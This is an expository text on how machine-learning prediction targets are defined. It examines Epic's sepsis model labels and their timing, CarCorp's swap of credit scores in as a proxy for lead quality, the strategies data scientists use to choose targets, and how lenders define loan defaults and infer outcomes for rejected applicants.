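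Sepsis has no marker as clear as death, the label used for pneumonia, so Epic had to decide which patients had sepsis and when it began. The company developed its model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher who later helped evaluate the model, explained in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* that the positive cases were those hospitals had billed as sepsis. Onset was defined as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

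A model trained this way learns to predict whether staff will recognise sepsis, act on it and bill for it. If staff missed a case, the patient is labelled as not having sepsis, and training lowers the scores of similar patients. Epic also gave the model antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order helps predict a label based on clinicians' suspicions, but by the time the order appears, the clinician already suspects sepsis.

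Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, measured how often billing codes miss severe sepsis. Trained doctors reviewed 10,334 patient charts from ten German hospitals and found 1,310 cases. After weighting the sample to represent all the hospitals' patients, the researchers estimated that only 30.7% of cases had the right code. The share was 56.2% when someone had written "sepsis" in the chart and 5.5% when no one had. Staff were more likely to write it when several organs were failing, and less likely when the infection was pneumonia. German hospitals bill under different rules, so 30.7% is not an estimate for Epic's three health systems, but coders who work from charts will tend to miss what the charts leave out in any country.

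### The Michigan evaluation and Epic's reply

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a case as sepsis if it met the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance criteria, or if it had both a diagnosis code and measured signs of inflammation and organ failure. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic's information sheet listed at least 0.76.

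At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). Clinicians still gave 60% of the missed patients timely antibiotics. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis (7% of cases) who had not received timely antibiotics, and this is the best measure of what it could add to ordinary care. Staff would have to assess 15 patients to find one with sepsis if they responded only to each patient's first alert, or 109 to find one who developed sepsis within four hours if they responded to every alert.

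Epic disputed the conclusions. A spokesperson said the system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated it with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Epic also objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. A low threshold does increase the number of alerts, but Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. The threshold doesn't affect the AUC, and a higher one would have missed even more cases.

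The same billing codes weaken studies that compare deaths before and after a hospital adopts the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes one such study, which identified sepsis patients by their codes and found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after adoption. If the alerts led staff to code milder cases as sepsis, the death rate among coded patients would fall even if nobody's treatment improved.

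In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that they and Epic differed over "the onset and timing of sepsis". The researchers did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

### Moving the moment when sepsis begins

A hypothetical patient's blood pressure starts to fall at 08:00. A doctor orders a blood culture at 10:00, and the last test result needed to meet the formal definition of sepsis arrives at 13:00. Each column of the table uses a different one of these times as the start of sepsis. The model raises alerts at 07:00, 09:00 and 12:00.

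| Alert | Onset at 08:00 (first signs) | Onset at 10:00 (first order) | Onset at 13:00 (definition met) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | 1 hour early | 3 hours early | 6 hours early |
| 09:00 | 1 hour late | 1 hour early | 4 hours early |
| 12:00 | 4 hours late | 2 hours late | 1 hour early |

All the times are invented, and the patient and the model are the same in every column. An evaluator who uses the 13:00 onset counts the noon alert as a success, although the doctor had ordered the culture two hours earlier.

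Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect of this choice on Epic's model. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a blood chemical that rises in severe illness, as signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. They then evaluated the model three times, using a patient's highest score in each period and an alert threshold of 6.

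| Predictions that count | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any of the four kinds of order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Epic's model did no better than chance before staff had acted. Part of the fall occurred because less information is available about a patient early on. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the criteria for sepsis were met. To separate this effect from any reliance on clinicians' actions, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger fall suggests that Epic's model depended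 partly on what clinicians were doing. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of its inputs encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, "perhaps unintentionally", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. An Epic spokesperson replied that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes.

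In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases and said when they would begin antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that many developers use as a training label. Even if a model predicted this label perfectly three hours in advance, its warning would come four hours after the clinicians' average starting time.

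### Version 2

Epic released a redesigned sepsis model in 2022. It used a large collection of decision trees instead of logistic regression, took its labels from the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and let each hospital system retrain it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned version 2 to its own data. Version 2 beat version 1 at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. They then repeated Kamran and colleagues' check by moving the onset back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model correctly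 predicted sepsis, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. This is good evidence that the redesign fixed much of the timing problem.

False alarms remain common. When each site's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get a very different number of alerts.

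Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on local records from the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts, then ran it silently on 198,494 encounters there. They scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis, which gave between 2,366 and 5,832 cases. The AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.85 for the CDC's definition and 0.94 for one based on US hospital quality reporting. The last result counts in the model's favour because that definition dates the onset of sepsis from abnormal vital signs with organ failure, not from an order.

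Their check on timing is less reassuring than it looks because, under Sepsis-3, they set the onset at the earliest qualifying culture or antibiotic. Discarding predictions made after someone ordered cultures or antibiotics therefore removes very few, so it is unsurprising that the AUC did not fall. When they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of precision rose at the same time, so the mix of patients may have changed, and lost clues may not explain the whole drop. Even 0.75 is far better than version 1's 0.47 at Michigan.

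The unit of scoring also affects measured performance. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86 when each patient was judged by their highest score. This method uses only scores from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, but scores from the whole stay for everyone else. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for those with it, so there was less time for a false alarm.

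When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, cut the AUC to 0.53. Early false alerts could silence later true ones. Dutta and colleagues, using the locally trained model and a somewhat different method, got an AUC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, so hospitals that skip local training may not match the better published results.

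### Patients the sepsis labels leave out

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model meets the test for an embedded goal. Independent researchers measured sepsis separately from Epic's label, and the model's apparent skill came mostly from periods when clinicians were already acting. The evidence does not establish whether anyone at Epic weighed the alternatives. Singh said using billing codes to define sepsis was not the norm, but he asked people not to ridicule the company.

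Evidence that the label hid a high-risk group is weaker. A treatment-based label poses the greatest risk to patients whose sepsis nobody noticed. In Kamran and colleagues' data, 228 of the 3,766 patients with sepsis (about 6%) had none of the four kinds of order. This is probably an undercount, because one of the two definitions used to find cases requires cultures and antibiotics. Nobody has shown how version 1 scored these patients. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from Michigan Medicine, describes a study of nine hospitals in which version 1 did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients, which would be true under any label.

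Version 2's label is closer to the illness itself, but it still depends on treatment. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis includes no patient whose sepsis went untreated. Also, if an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient may then meet the definition, which makes the alert look correct. Sepsis rates stayed level when the four health systems switched to version 2, which is some reassurance, although all four had already been using version 1's alerts.

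A separate exclusion rule affects patients who deteriorate fastest. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of care if a patient has no blood count yet, because early scores proved erratic. The evaluators therefore left out anyone who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at one site and 30.1% at the University of Michigan, where it lowered the measured rate of sepsis from 5.9% to 4.1%. The researchers report the exclusion, and staff may already have been treating many of these patients. But the published AUC does not measure how well the model performs on them, and a hospital that is slow to run blood counts will have more of them.

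To find out how version 2 scores untreated patients, doctors would have to read the charts, as they did in the German study. Wong, Currey and colleagues call chart review the criterion standard, but with 227,091 encounters they relied on automated criteria.

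## Car-finance leads sorted by a credit score of 500

Companies usually choose what to predict in meetings that outsiders don't attend, but some of these choices are on record, unlike Epic's choice of a sepsis label. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, could report on some of these meetings because one of the two had taken a job as a data scientist at DataVector, their pseudonym for a large US e-commerce and media business that owns firms in fields such as health and cars. Over six months in 2017, the researcher led two projects, took part in many others, conducted more than 50 interviews and wrote over 400 pages of field notes.

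The project was for CarCorp, a DataVector subsidiary that sells car dealers information about people who need a car loan but have poor credit. Their credit scores are between about 300 and 600, on a scale that runs to 850, or their credit history is short. Many don't know who would lend to them and find it hard to negotiate interest rates, so they submit their details online for interested dealers to contact them. CarCorp calls each person's details a "lead".

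### From keeping dealers to predicting credit scores

CarCorp wanted dealers to keep buying its leads, and the project manager believed they would if the leads were better. Nothing in the company's records measured the quality of a lead, and the staff disagreed about what made one good. Some judged a lead by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business. After long discussion, the business team defined quality as how likely the person was to buy a car, or be able to finance one, at the dealer who received the lead.

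One dealer may finance a person whom another refuses. The business team and the data scientists therefore agreed that a good lead was one that a particular dealer would finance, and that the model should match people with dealers. To train it, the data scientists needed to know which leads each dealer had approved. CarCorp handled nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers reported their decisions, because they gained little by doing so. The data scientists declared the matching task impossible and told the business team to invest in collecting dealers' decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

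The business team turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. One of its analysts explained that two people might have the same age, income and housing payment but very different scores, so a dealer could finance one and not the other. A dealer that kept receiving leads it could not finance would stop buying them. Adding scores to the data had already improved CarCorp's predictions of who would get a loan.

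Only about 10% of leads, roughly 100,000, came with a score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law, bars CarCorp from getting a person's exact score from a credit bureau without consent, and people have no reason to give that consent to a company that doesn't lend. CarCorp had to rely on scores that people had reported to a few of its business partners and on scores included with leads it bought from lending agencies. The business team asked whether machine learning could predict scores for the other 90%, a task its own analysts had found difficult with traditional statistics.

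The analyst valued scores because they distinguished people who looked identical in the rest of the data. But a model that predicted scores from that data would have given those people the same prediction unless it had new information about them. The model might still have been useful, because CarCorp had few dealer decisions to train it on and many more scores.

### Merging the ranges into two classes

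CarCorp's partners grouped credit scores into different ranges. One might put a score of 490 in the range 476–525 and another in 451–500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile the ranges, the business analysts found a shortcut. According to market research and common wisdom in the trade, a person with a score above 500 was much more likely to get a loan. If only that threshold mattered, the data scientist could merge the lower ranges into one class and the higher ranges into another. He no longer had to reconcile overlapping ranges such as 376–425 and 401–450, because both were below 500.

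The model now had to predict whether a person's score was above 500, and dealers' actual decisions were no longer part of the target. This is category merging applied to the label, so in the earlier notation it changes *Y′* but not the inputs *g*(*X*). The merged label treats scores of 510 and 590 as equally good, and scores of 320 and 495 as equally bad.

Merging solved the problem of overlaps except at the cut at 500. One partner's ranges of 451–500 and 501–550 caused no trouble, because they already split at 500. But the range 476–525 contained people on both sides, and a great many leads were in it. The data scientist tried several ways to separate them, but his models were at best slightly better than chance. Mistakes near the cut matter especially in this business, which depends on finding people just above it.

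The data scientists also tried free tax statistics for each postal area, but these did not improve the model. The credit bureau Experian sold more data, but they could not tell whether it would help unless the company bought it first. The company decided not to buy it, and halted the project two months later.

Passi and Jackson (2018), in *Trust in Data Science*, describe what is evidently the same project under other pseudonyms and report two further decisions about which records to keep. Early on, the data scientist noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month. He doubted that such people would need this kind of loan and wanted to remove them as noise. In a meeting, the director of data science and the chief technology officer, who knew more about borrowers, kept him from excluding real customers by pointing out that someone with a good salary may have run up debts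 or gone bankrupt.

Later, the data scientist deleted every lead in the 476–525 range, and the model reached an accuracy of 76%. He admitted this was imperfect but thought it a good way forward. Passi and Jackson define accuracy here as the share of leads the model placed above 500 that really were above 500. They compare the 76% with a coin flip, but the right comparison depends on what share of the remaining leads were above 500, which they don't report. If 70% were, a model that placed every lead above 500 would have scored 70%.

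As in the autism study that left out borderline cases, the test no longer included the hardest cases, though they would have come up again when the model was in use. These people were ordinary customers whose label was uncertain, and there were too many of them to count as edge cases.

The director of data science proposed a pilot to see whether lenders thought the leads had improved. The pilot would have checked the final definition of a good lead against something close to the original goal. The business team declined because the model was a neural network and nobody had explained to them how it reached its results. One manager recalled being asked little more than "do you like these numbers?" at the presentation.

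### A chain of proxies

Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. The credit score stood in for a dealer's decision, the decision stood in for whether a person could get a loan, and that stood in for the quality of the lead. CarCorp wanted good leads as a way to keep its dealers. Each substitution was reasonable, but small mismatches add up. If each quantity had a correlation of 0.8 with the next (an invented figure), all the relationships were linear, and each quantity was related to more distant ones only through its neighbours, the correlation between credit scores and keeping dealers would be 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. CarCorp had too few dealer decisions to measure the real correlations well.

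By the end, staff were judging the project by how well it predicted credit scores, the last of its proxies. The business analyst said it failed because scores are hard to predict among people who nearly all have bad credit. People have good credit for much the same reason, he said, but there are thousands of reasons for bad credit, including divorce and gambling, and the data did not record them. He thought a model could have distinguished a score of 750 from one of 450. That may be true, but CarCorp's original goal was to keep its dealers, and predicting scores was only one possible way to do that.

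### What each definition would have meant for borrowers

Suppose Ana has a credit score of 470 and a steady job, and a dealer near her has often financed people like her. Ben has a score of 530, but dealers have rarely financed people like him. A model that matched people with dealers would send Ana's details to the nearby dealer and Ben's to whichever dealer seemed most likely to accept him, or to nobody if his chance of acceptance fell below a minimum set by CarCorp. A model based on the 500 rule would send Ben's details to a dealer, while Ana's might never reach one.

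Passi and Barocas point out that the matching version would give most people some chance of a loan, but would also repeat any prejudice in dealers' past decisions. The 500 rule might lead dealers to consider people they would previously have ignored, but it makes the score the only criterion. They don't think it is obvious which concern is more serious.

Both versions defined a good lead as one that suited a dealer. None of the definitions included whether the borrower would get a fair interest rate or could keep up the payments, so someone who took out a ruinous loan would have counted as a good lead. To include repayment, CarCorp would also have had to decide what counts as a default.

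Passi and Barocas report that the staff discussed at length what dealers wanted but did not explicitly debate the ethical implications of the system. Practical matters, such as the available data and the cost of buying more, shaped the target much more than anyone's moral views. The case is good evidence that a team can debate a target for months and still leave out the people it affects. The model never predicted its label well and CarCorp halted the project, so the case does not show a working model with an embedded goal, and the effects on borrowers are hypothetical.

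Passi and Barocas studied one company. They chose this project because it showed the work of defining the problem especially clearly, although they saw similar dynamics in several other projects. The researcher was a member of the company's data science team, which may also have affected what people said. Passi and Jackson note that business staff hesitated to criticise the team in front of one of its members.

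Some lenders with similar gaps in their data collect more of it, whereas CarCorp changed what it was trying to predict. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) reports on nine months of fieldwork among startups, banks and other lenders in Nairobi. Many young people and rural women in Kenya have no file at a credit bureau, and one company, Safaricom, holds most of the country's mobile payment data. Several startups therefore collected borrowers' text messages, which record everything from utility bills to food purchases. This gave the startups more inputs but reduced borrowers' privacy.

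### How other data scientists choose a target

Most data scientists have to work with records that someone collected for another purpose. Guerdan and colleagues, whose interviews with fifteen data scientists appeared earlier, found that they weighed five criteria when choosing a target variable:

- validity, or whether the variable measures the intended concept
- predictive performance
- simplicity
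- portability, or whether the definition would work in other places
- the resources the project would need

Guerdan and colleagues suggest that the interviewees were stricter about performance than about validity because performance is easy to reduce to one number.

When a target failed one of these criteria, the data scientists changed it. Guerdan and colleagues describe five strategies for doing this, and they classify CarCorp's switch from dealer decisions to credit scores as swapping.

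| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Adopts a target from a similar project | A college grade average above 3.0, for a model to inform admissions |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes | "Work ethic", from school grades and test scores together |
| Swapping | Replaces the target with another outcome | The diabetes project's switch to kidney function |
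| Bridging | Uses a cheap measure and checks it against a better, scarcer one | Performance on an early online lesson in place of a reading test |
| Refining | Adjusts the definition of the target | 20 to 30 rounds of changes to a definition of disease in pets |

Guerdan and colleagues call this way of working bricolage, or making do with the materials at hand, and argue that it sometimes produces good measures. The data scientist who measured work ethic trained a model to predict students' grades from their test scores, and treated lower grades than predicted as a sign of poor work ethic. While teaching a first-year class, the same person found that students with low ratings were more willing to copy homework. The ratings also matched which students later stayed and graduated. The classroom evidence is informal and comes from the measure's designer, but the designer did not control retention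 or graduation.

The bridging example includes a stronger check of its estimates. A company with an online learning platform wanted to know whether rewriting its material helped weak readers, but it had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools, and its data scientist didn't want to take more class time for testing. The team trained a model to estimate reading ability from how students handled an early lesson, checked the estimates against the scores it had, and used them for everyone else. CarCorp could have tried a smaller check of this kind by comparing its 500 rule with the few dealer decisions it had.

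Teams can also choose simple targets for poor reasons. One data scientist built a measure of student engagement from several outcomes, but engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features. The data scientist went back to a single outcome that was easier to defend.

As a possible remedy, some researchers recommend requiring teams to choose the target before they train any model. Guerdan and colleagues object that data scientists often discover what their data can support only by working with it. They suggest that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion at the start, so that validity does not slip a little with every change. CarCorp's team could have decided in advance how closely a substitute had to track dealers' decisions.

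The interviews show how data scientists remember and explain their choices, which may differ from what they did. Guerdan and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks, spoke only to data scientists, and covered only education and health care. Many of the quoted examples come from very experienced people, so the sample may make improvisation look more successful than it usually is.

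### When testing a new target takes seconds

CarCorp's staff spent months on a few definitions. Software can now train a model on each candidate target almost immediately, which makes it easier to compare many targets but also to drift towards whichever scores best. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, tested this with 48 students who had some training in machine learning.

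The students worked with survey data about college life during the COVID-19 pandemic. They had to choose a target that captured whether the pandemic had harmed a student's mental health or, in another task, academic performance. The data included neither, so the students built targets from ten yes-or-no survey answers. A target could be one answer or two joined by "or", which made 55 candidates. For each, the software trained a model and reported its sensitivity, the share of true cases it found. Guo and colleagues asked the students to consider both sensitivity and relevance to the goal, and let them decide how to balance the two.

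Each student used two of four versions of the software. One version gave no recommendations, and the other three ranked the candidates by sensitivity, by relevance, or by both. A language model produced the relevance score by comparing the candidate's wording with the goal's.

Students who received no recommendations, or recommendations ranked by sensitivity, chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant. Those without recommendations tended to start with relevant targets and move towards ones with higher sensitivity. Guo and colleagues call this performance bias and suggest that people pursue sensitivity because they can see it rise, while relevance takes judgement. Sensitivity alone is also a poor measure because it doesn't count false alarms, so a model that predicts yes for everyone scores 100%.

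When the software displayed a relevance score, students chose more relevant targets and gave up some sensitivity. This result is partly circular because Guo and colleagues used the same score to grade the choices, but they found the same pattern when they graded them again using the students' own judgements of relevance. The language model also matched people's judgements about as well as people matched one another's, although similar wording is a crude guide to whether a target suits its purpose.

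The problem may be smaller among professionals than in the experiment. Guo and colleagues had picked the survey answers so that relevance and performance conflicted, the students had at most fifteen minutes for each task, and nobody would use the models. Experts may also care less about a high score. But the drift barely showed in the students' own assessments. Whichever version they used, they rated their final targets "moderately relevant", and their confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between versions.

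## What lenders count as a default, and whom they leave out

CarCorp halted its project before anyone had to define a loan default. A lender must do so before it can train a credit-scoring model, which estimates from an applicant's details how likely the applicant is to default. The lender must also decide how long to watch each loan and how to count borrowers who fall behind and then catch up. Regulators and statisticians have argued over these choices in public for decades, so the target of a credit model has usually had more outside scrutiny than Epic's sepsis label, but the people missing from the data are harder to examine.

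### From loan records to good and bad

A developer starts with an observation date for each loan, usually the day the borrower applied, and uses as inputs only what the lender knew on that day. The outcome window is the period afterwards in which the developer looks for missed payments. This window is a year or more because loans go bad slowly, according to *Comment* (Gayler, 2006), a credit-scoring consultant's reply to a paper by the statistician David Hand. Gathering enough applications and building the model add more time, so the oldest records are often three years old when the lender starts using the model. Lenders commonly keep using it for another three years, and sometimes for more than five.

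Each loan then gets a label based on how late its payments ever became during the window. "Bad" usually means 90 days late, and sometimes 60. Some developers put loans that fell behind by less than that in an "indeterminate" class and drop them before training. *Banking retail consumer finance data generator* (2011), which describes a program that produces artificial loan records, calls a loan good if it was never more than one instalment behind and bad if it was ever more than three behind. It classes most other loans as indeterminate, although it calls the need for such a class questionable.

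Developers also drop loans that are too recent to have a full outcome window, and loans that ended in fraud or the borrower's death, which they often treat as unrelated to creditworthiness. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of a US bank regulator's examination manual dated March 2007, notes that banks lending to people with strong credit tend to require enough credit history before they count an account as good. According to the manual, a sample normally includes at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. If 4% of loans go bad, a lender needs 25,000 loans to find 1,000 bad ones, which gives a small lender a reason to choose a definition that counts more loans as bad.

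### Official definitions and one documented model

Under the best-known part of the definition in Basel II, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, borrowers are in default when they are 90 days late on a material balance or have been over their credit limit for 90 days. *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit risk scenarios* (2019) explains that the aim is to find a "point of no return", after which most borrowers who are behind will stay behind. The large credit rating agencies share this aim but allow much less time. Moody's gives one day of grace and the others 10 to 30.

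The European Banking Authority, which sets banking standards for the EU, has a longer list. As *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) summarises it, any one of these is enough for a default:

- the borrower is more than 90 days late on a material obligation
- the borrower is in significant financial difficulty
- the lender restructures a troubled debt and loses at least 1% of its value
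- the borrower enters bankruptcy or similar proceedings
- the lender writes the debt off
- the lender sells the debt at a material loss because the borrower's credit has worsened
- other clear signs show that the borrower will not repay in full unless the lender seizes collateral

Several of the events that lenders count as defaults depend on what the lender does. Two banks with identical borrowers could record different numbers of defaults because one sells its troubled loans sooner.

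The accounting standard IFRS 9 presumes a 90-day threshold for default, but lets lenders use another if they can show it is reasonable, according to *Simulation-based optimisation of the timing of loan recovery across different portfolios* (2020). Lenders must apply their definition consistently. Basel II and IFRS 9 govern calculations of capital and expected losses, but a lender building a credit score has more freedom. The FDIC manual notes that the "bad" accounts in a scoring model need not match those the bank writes off.

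To find the point of no return in their own accounts, lenders run a roll rate analysis, which tabulates how many loans move from one stage of lateness to the next over a set period. *A Markov Chain approach to determine the optimal performance period* (2011) gives an example in which accounts that were 120 days late at some point in their first year had more than a 40% chance of defaulting in the next year. Up to 60% of those accounts therefore did not default in that time, so even 120 days was hardly a point of no return. According to the paper, lenders don't simply wait for write-offs because there are few of them and managers who want their loans to look healthy may hold the number down.

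*Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (Rida, 2019) describes a model built to rank applicants for car loans at an unnamed bank. A loan counted as bad if it was ever 60 or more days late within 18 months, including repossessions and charge-offs (loans the lender has written off as losses). Every other loan counted as good, and there was no indeterminate class. A borrower who repeatedly fell 45 days behind therefore counted as good, as did one who stopped paying in the second year and reached 60 days late in month 19.

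The model did somewhat better than the bank's existing one, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.77 on later loans that Rida had kept out of training. Of the 85,967 loans it ranked as the riskiest fifth, 5,157 (6.0%) went bad, and the rest met the definition of good. The main exclusion Rida recorded was by credit score, as the training data covered only customers with a car-loan credit score above 660. The documentation warns against using the model for anyone below that.

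### The borrowers in the middle

Suppose a lender has 1,000 loans with complete outcome windows. Of these, 40 became 90 days late, 60 peaked at between 30 and 89 days late, and 900 were never 30 days late. If the lender counts the middle group as good, the bad rate is 4.0%. If it drops them, the rate is 40 out of 940, or about 4.3%. If it counts them as bad, the rate is 10%. Counting them as good or bad sets their label (*Y′* in the earlier notation), while dropping them changes which records remain (*K*).

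These totals don't show who was in the middle group. Suppose that 200 of the borrowers have irregular incomes, perhaps from seasonal work, and the other 800 have steady ones. All the numbers are invented.

| | Irregular income | Steady income |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 200 | 800 |
| Reached 90 days late | 10 | 30 |
| Peaked at 30 to 89 days late | 45 | 15 |
| Did neither | 145 | 755 |
| Bad rate, middle group counted good | 5.0% | 3.8% |
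| Bad rate, middle group dropped | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| Bad rate, middle group counted bad | 27.5% | 5.6% |

Dropping the middle group removes more than a fifth of the borrowers with irregular incomes and less than 2% of the others. Most of the removed borrowers missed a payment or two and caught up. Some were still behind when the window closed and may later have fallen 90 days behind. The overall bad rate changes by only 0.3 percentage points, so a manager who checked only that figure would see little sign that the data had changed.

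Developers drop these loans because a model may learn more easily from clear cases. A payment 45 days late might mean a change of bank account or the start of serious trouble. But new applicants will include people who end up in the middle group, so a test set without them has the same flaw as CarCorp's test without the scores around 500. Training on the 940 clear cases and testing on all 1,000 would avoid that flaw, although the developer would still have to decide how to count the middle group in the test.

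The middle group outnumbers the defaulters, so it is not an edge case in the sense used here. Lateness that falls short of default can still count heavily against a borrower's next application. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) built a scorecard, a table of points that add up to a credit score, from public data that define default as more than 90 days late. Applicants get 8 points if they have never been 30 to 59 days late, lose 13 if it has happened once, and lose 29 if it has happened more often. A single episode therefore lowers the score by 21 points, more than twice the 9-point gap between the highest and lowest income bands.

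### Applicants with no repayment record

Repayment records are selected labels, meaning outcomes recorded only for people who were accepted in an earlier decision. A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. The abandoned coeliac project had the same problem, since only people chosen for testing had test results.

LendingClub, a US online lender, published files on both the loans it issued and the applications it rejected. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications from 2012, leaving out loans that had not reached a final outcome. LendingClub rejected 337,277 of them and issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16.2%) defaulted. Based on these records alone, the default rate for all applicants could have been anywhere from 2.2%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 88.6%, if none would have.

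A lender can narrow the range of possible default rates by assuming that rejected applicants behave like accepted ones with the same details. In the LendingClub data, rejected applicants often have no accepted counterpart, because the company issued no loans to the 46% of applicants with credit scores below 660, or to another 6% with no usable score. The loan amounts may also not be comparable, because the file of rejected applicants lists the amount requested, while the file of accepted ones may list a smaller amount that the credit department approved.

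Accepted and rejected applicants may differ in ways the lender did not record, even when their files look alike. Suppose 100 applicants have equally weak files. A loan officer meets them and approves the 20 who seem most reliable, of whom 2 default. If 24 of the other 80 would have defaulted, the default rate for the whole group would be 26%, but the rate in the lender's records is 10%. A model trained on those records would greatly underestimate the risk of lending to the next applicant with a weak file, especially if the model has replaced the loan officer.

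Reject inference is the practice of estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) and *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) review many versions of it, including these:

- Extrapolation uses a model trained on accepted borrowers to label the rejected applicants, then retrains on both groups.
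- Augmentation gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble rejected applicants.
- Heckman's two-stage method models the lender's decision and the borrower's repayment together, to allow for information that is not on file.
- Self-learning adds rejected applicants to the training data in stages, starting with those whose outcomes the model predicts most confidently.
- Some lenders buy credit bureau records that show how rejected applicants repaid other lenders.

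Only the bureau records contain new information about repayment. They cover only people who found credit elsewhere, possibly on different terms, and some lenders can't get them. The other methods rely on assumptions about people whose outcomes nobody saw.

Tests of these methods have been discouraging. The review in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* found little evidence that the established methods improve a scorecard. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) summarises a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik, which found that the necessary assumption holds only under narrow conditions. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls the practical benefits questionable. When rejections depended on information missing from the file, as in the loan officer example, the inference rests entirely on expert judgement, and nobody can test whether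 the result is right.

Some checks on lenders' rejections are close to circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025) trained a model on approved applicants to score small Malaysian businesses from their bank statements, then applied it to 264 rejected ones. The model rated 256 of them high risk, 8 medium and none low, and the paper concluded that the rejections were grounded in genuine signs of risk. This is weak evidence, because it shows only that the rejected firms resembled the approved firms that had trouble repaying. None of the 264 has a repayment record, so if the model is wrong about firms of this kind, the check can't reveal it.

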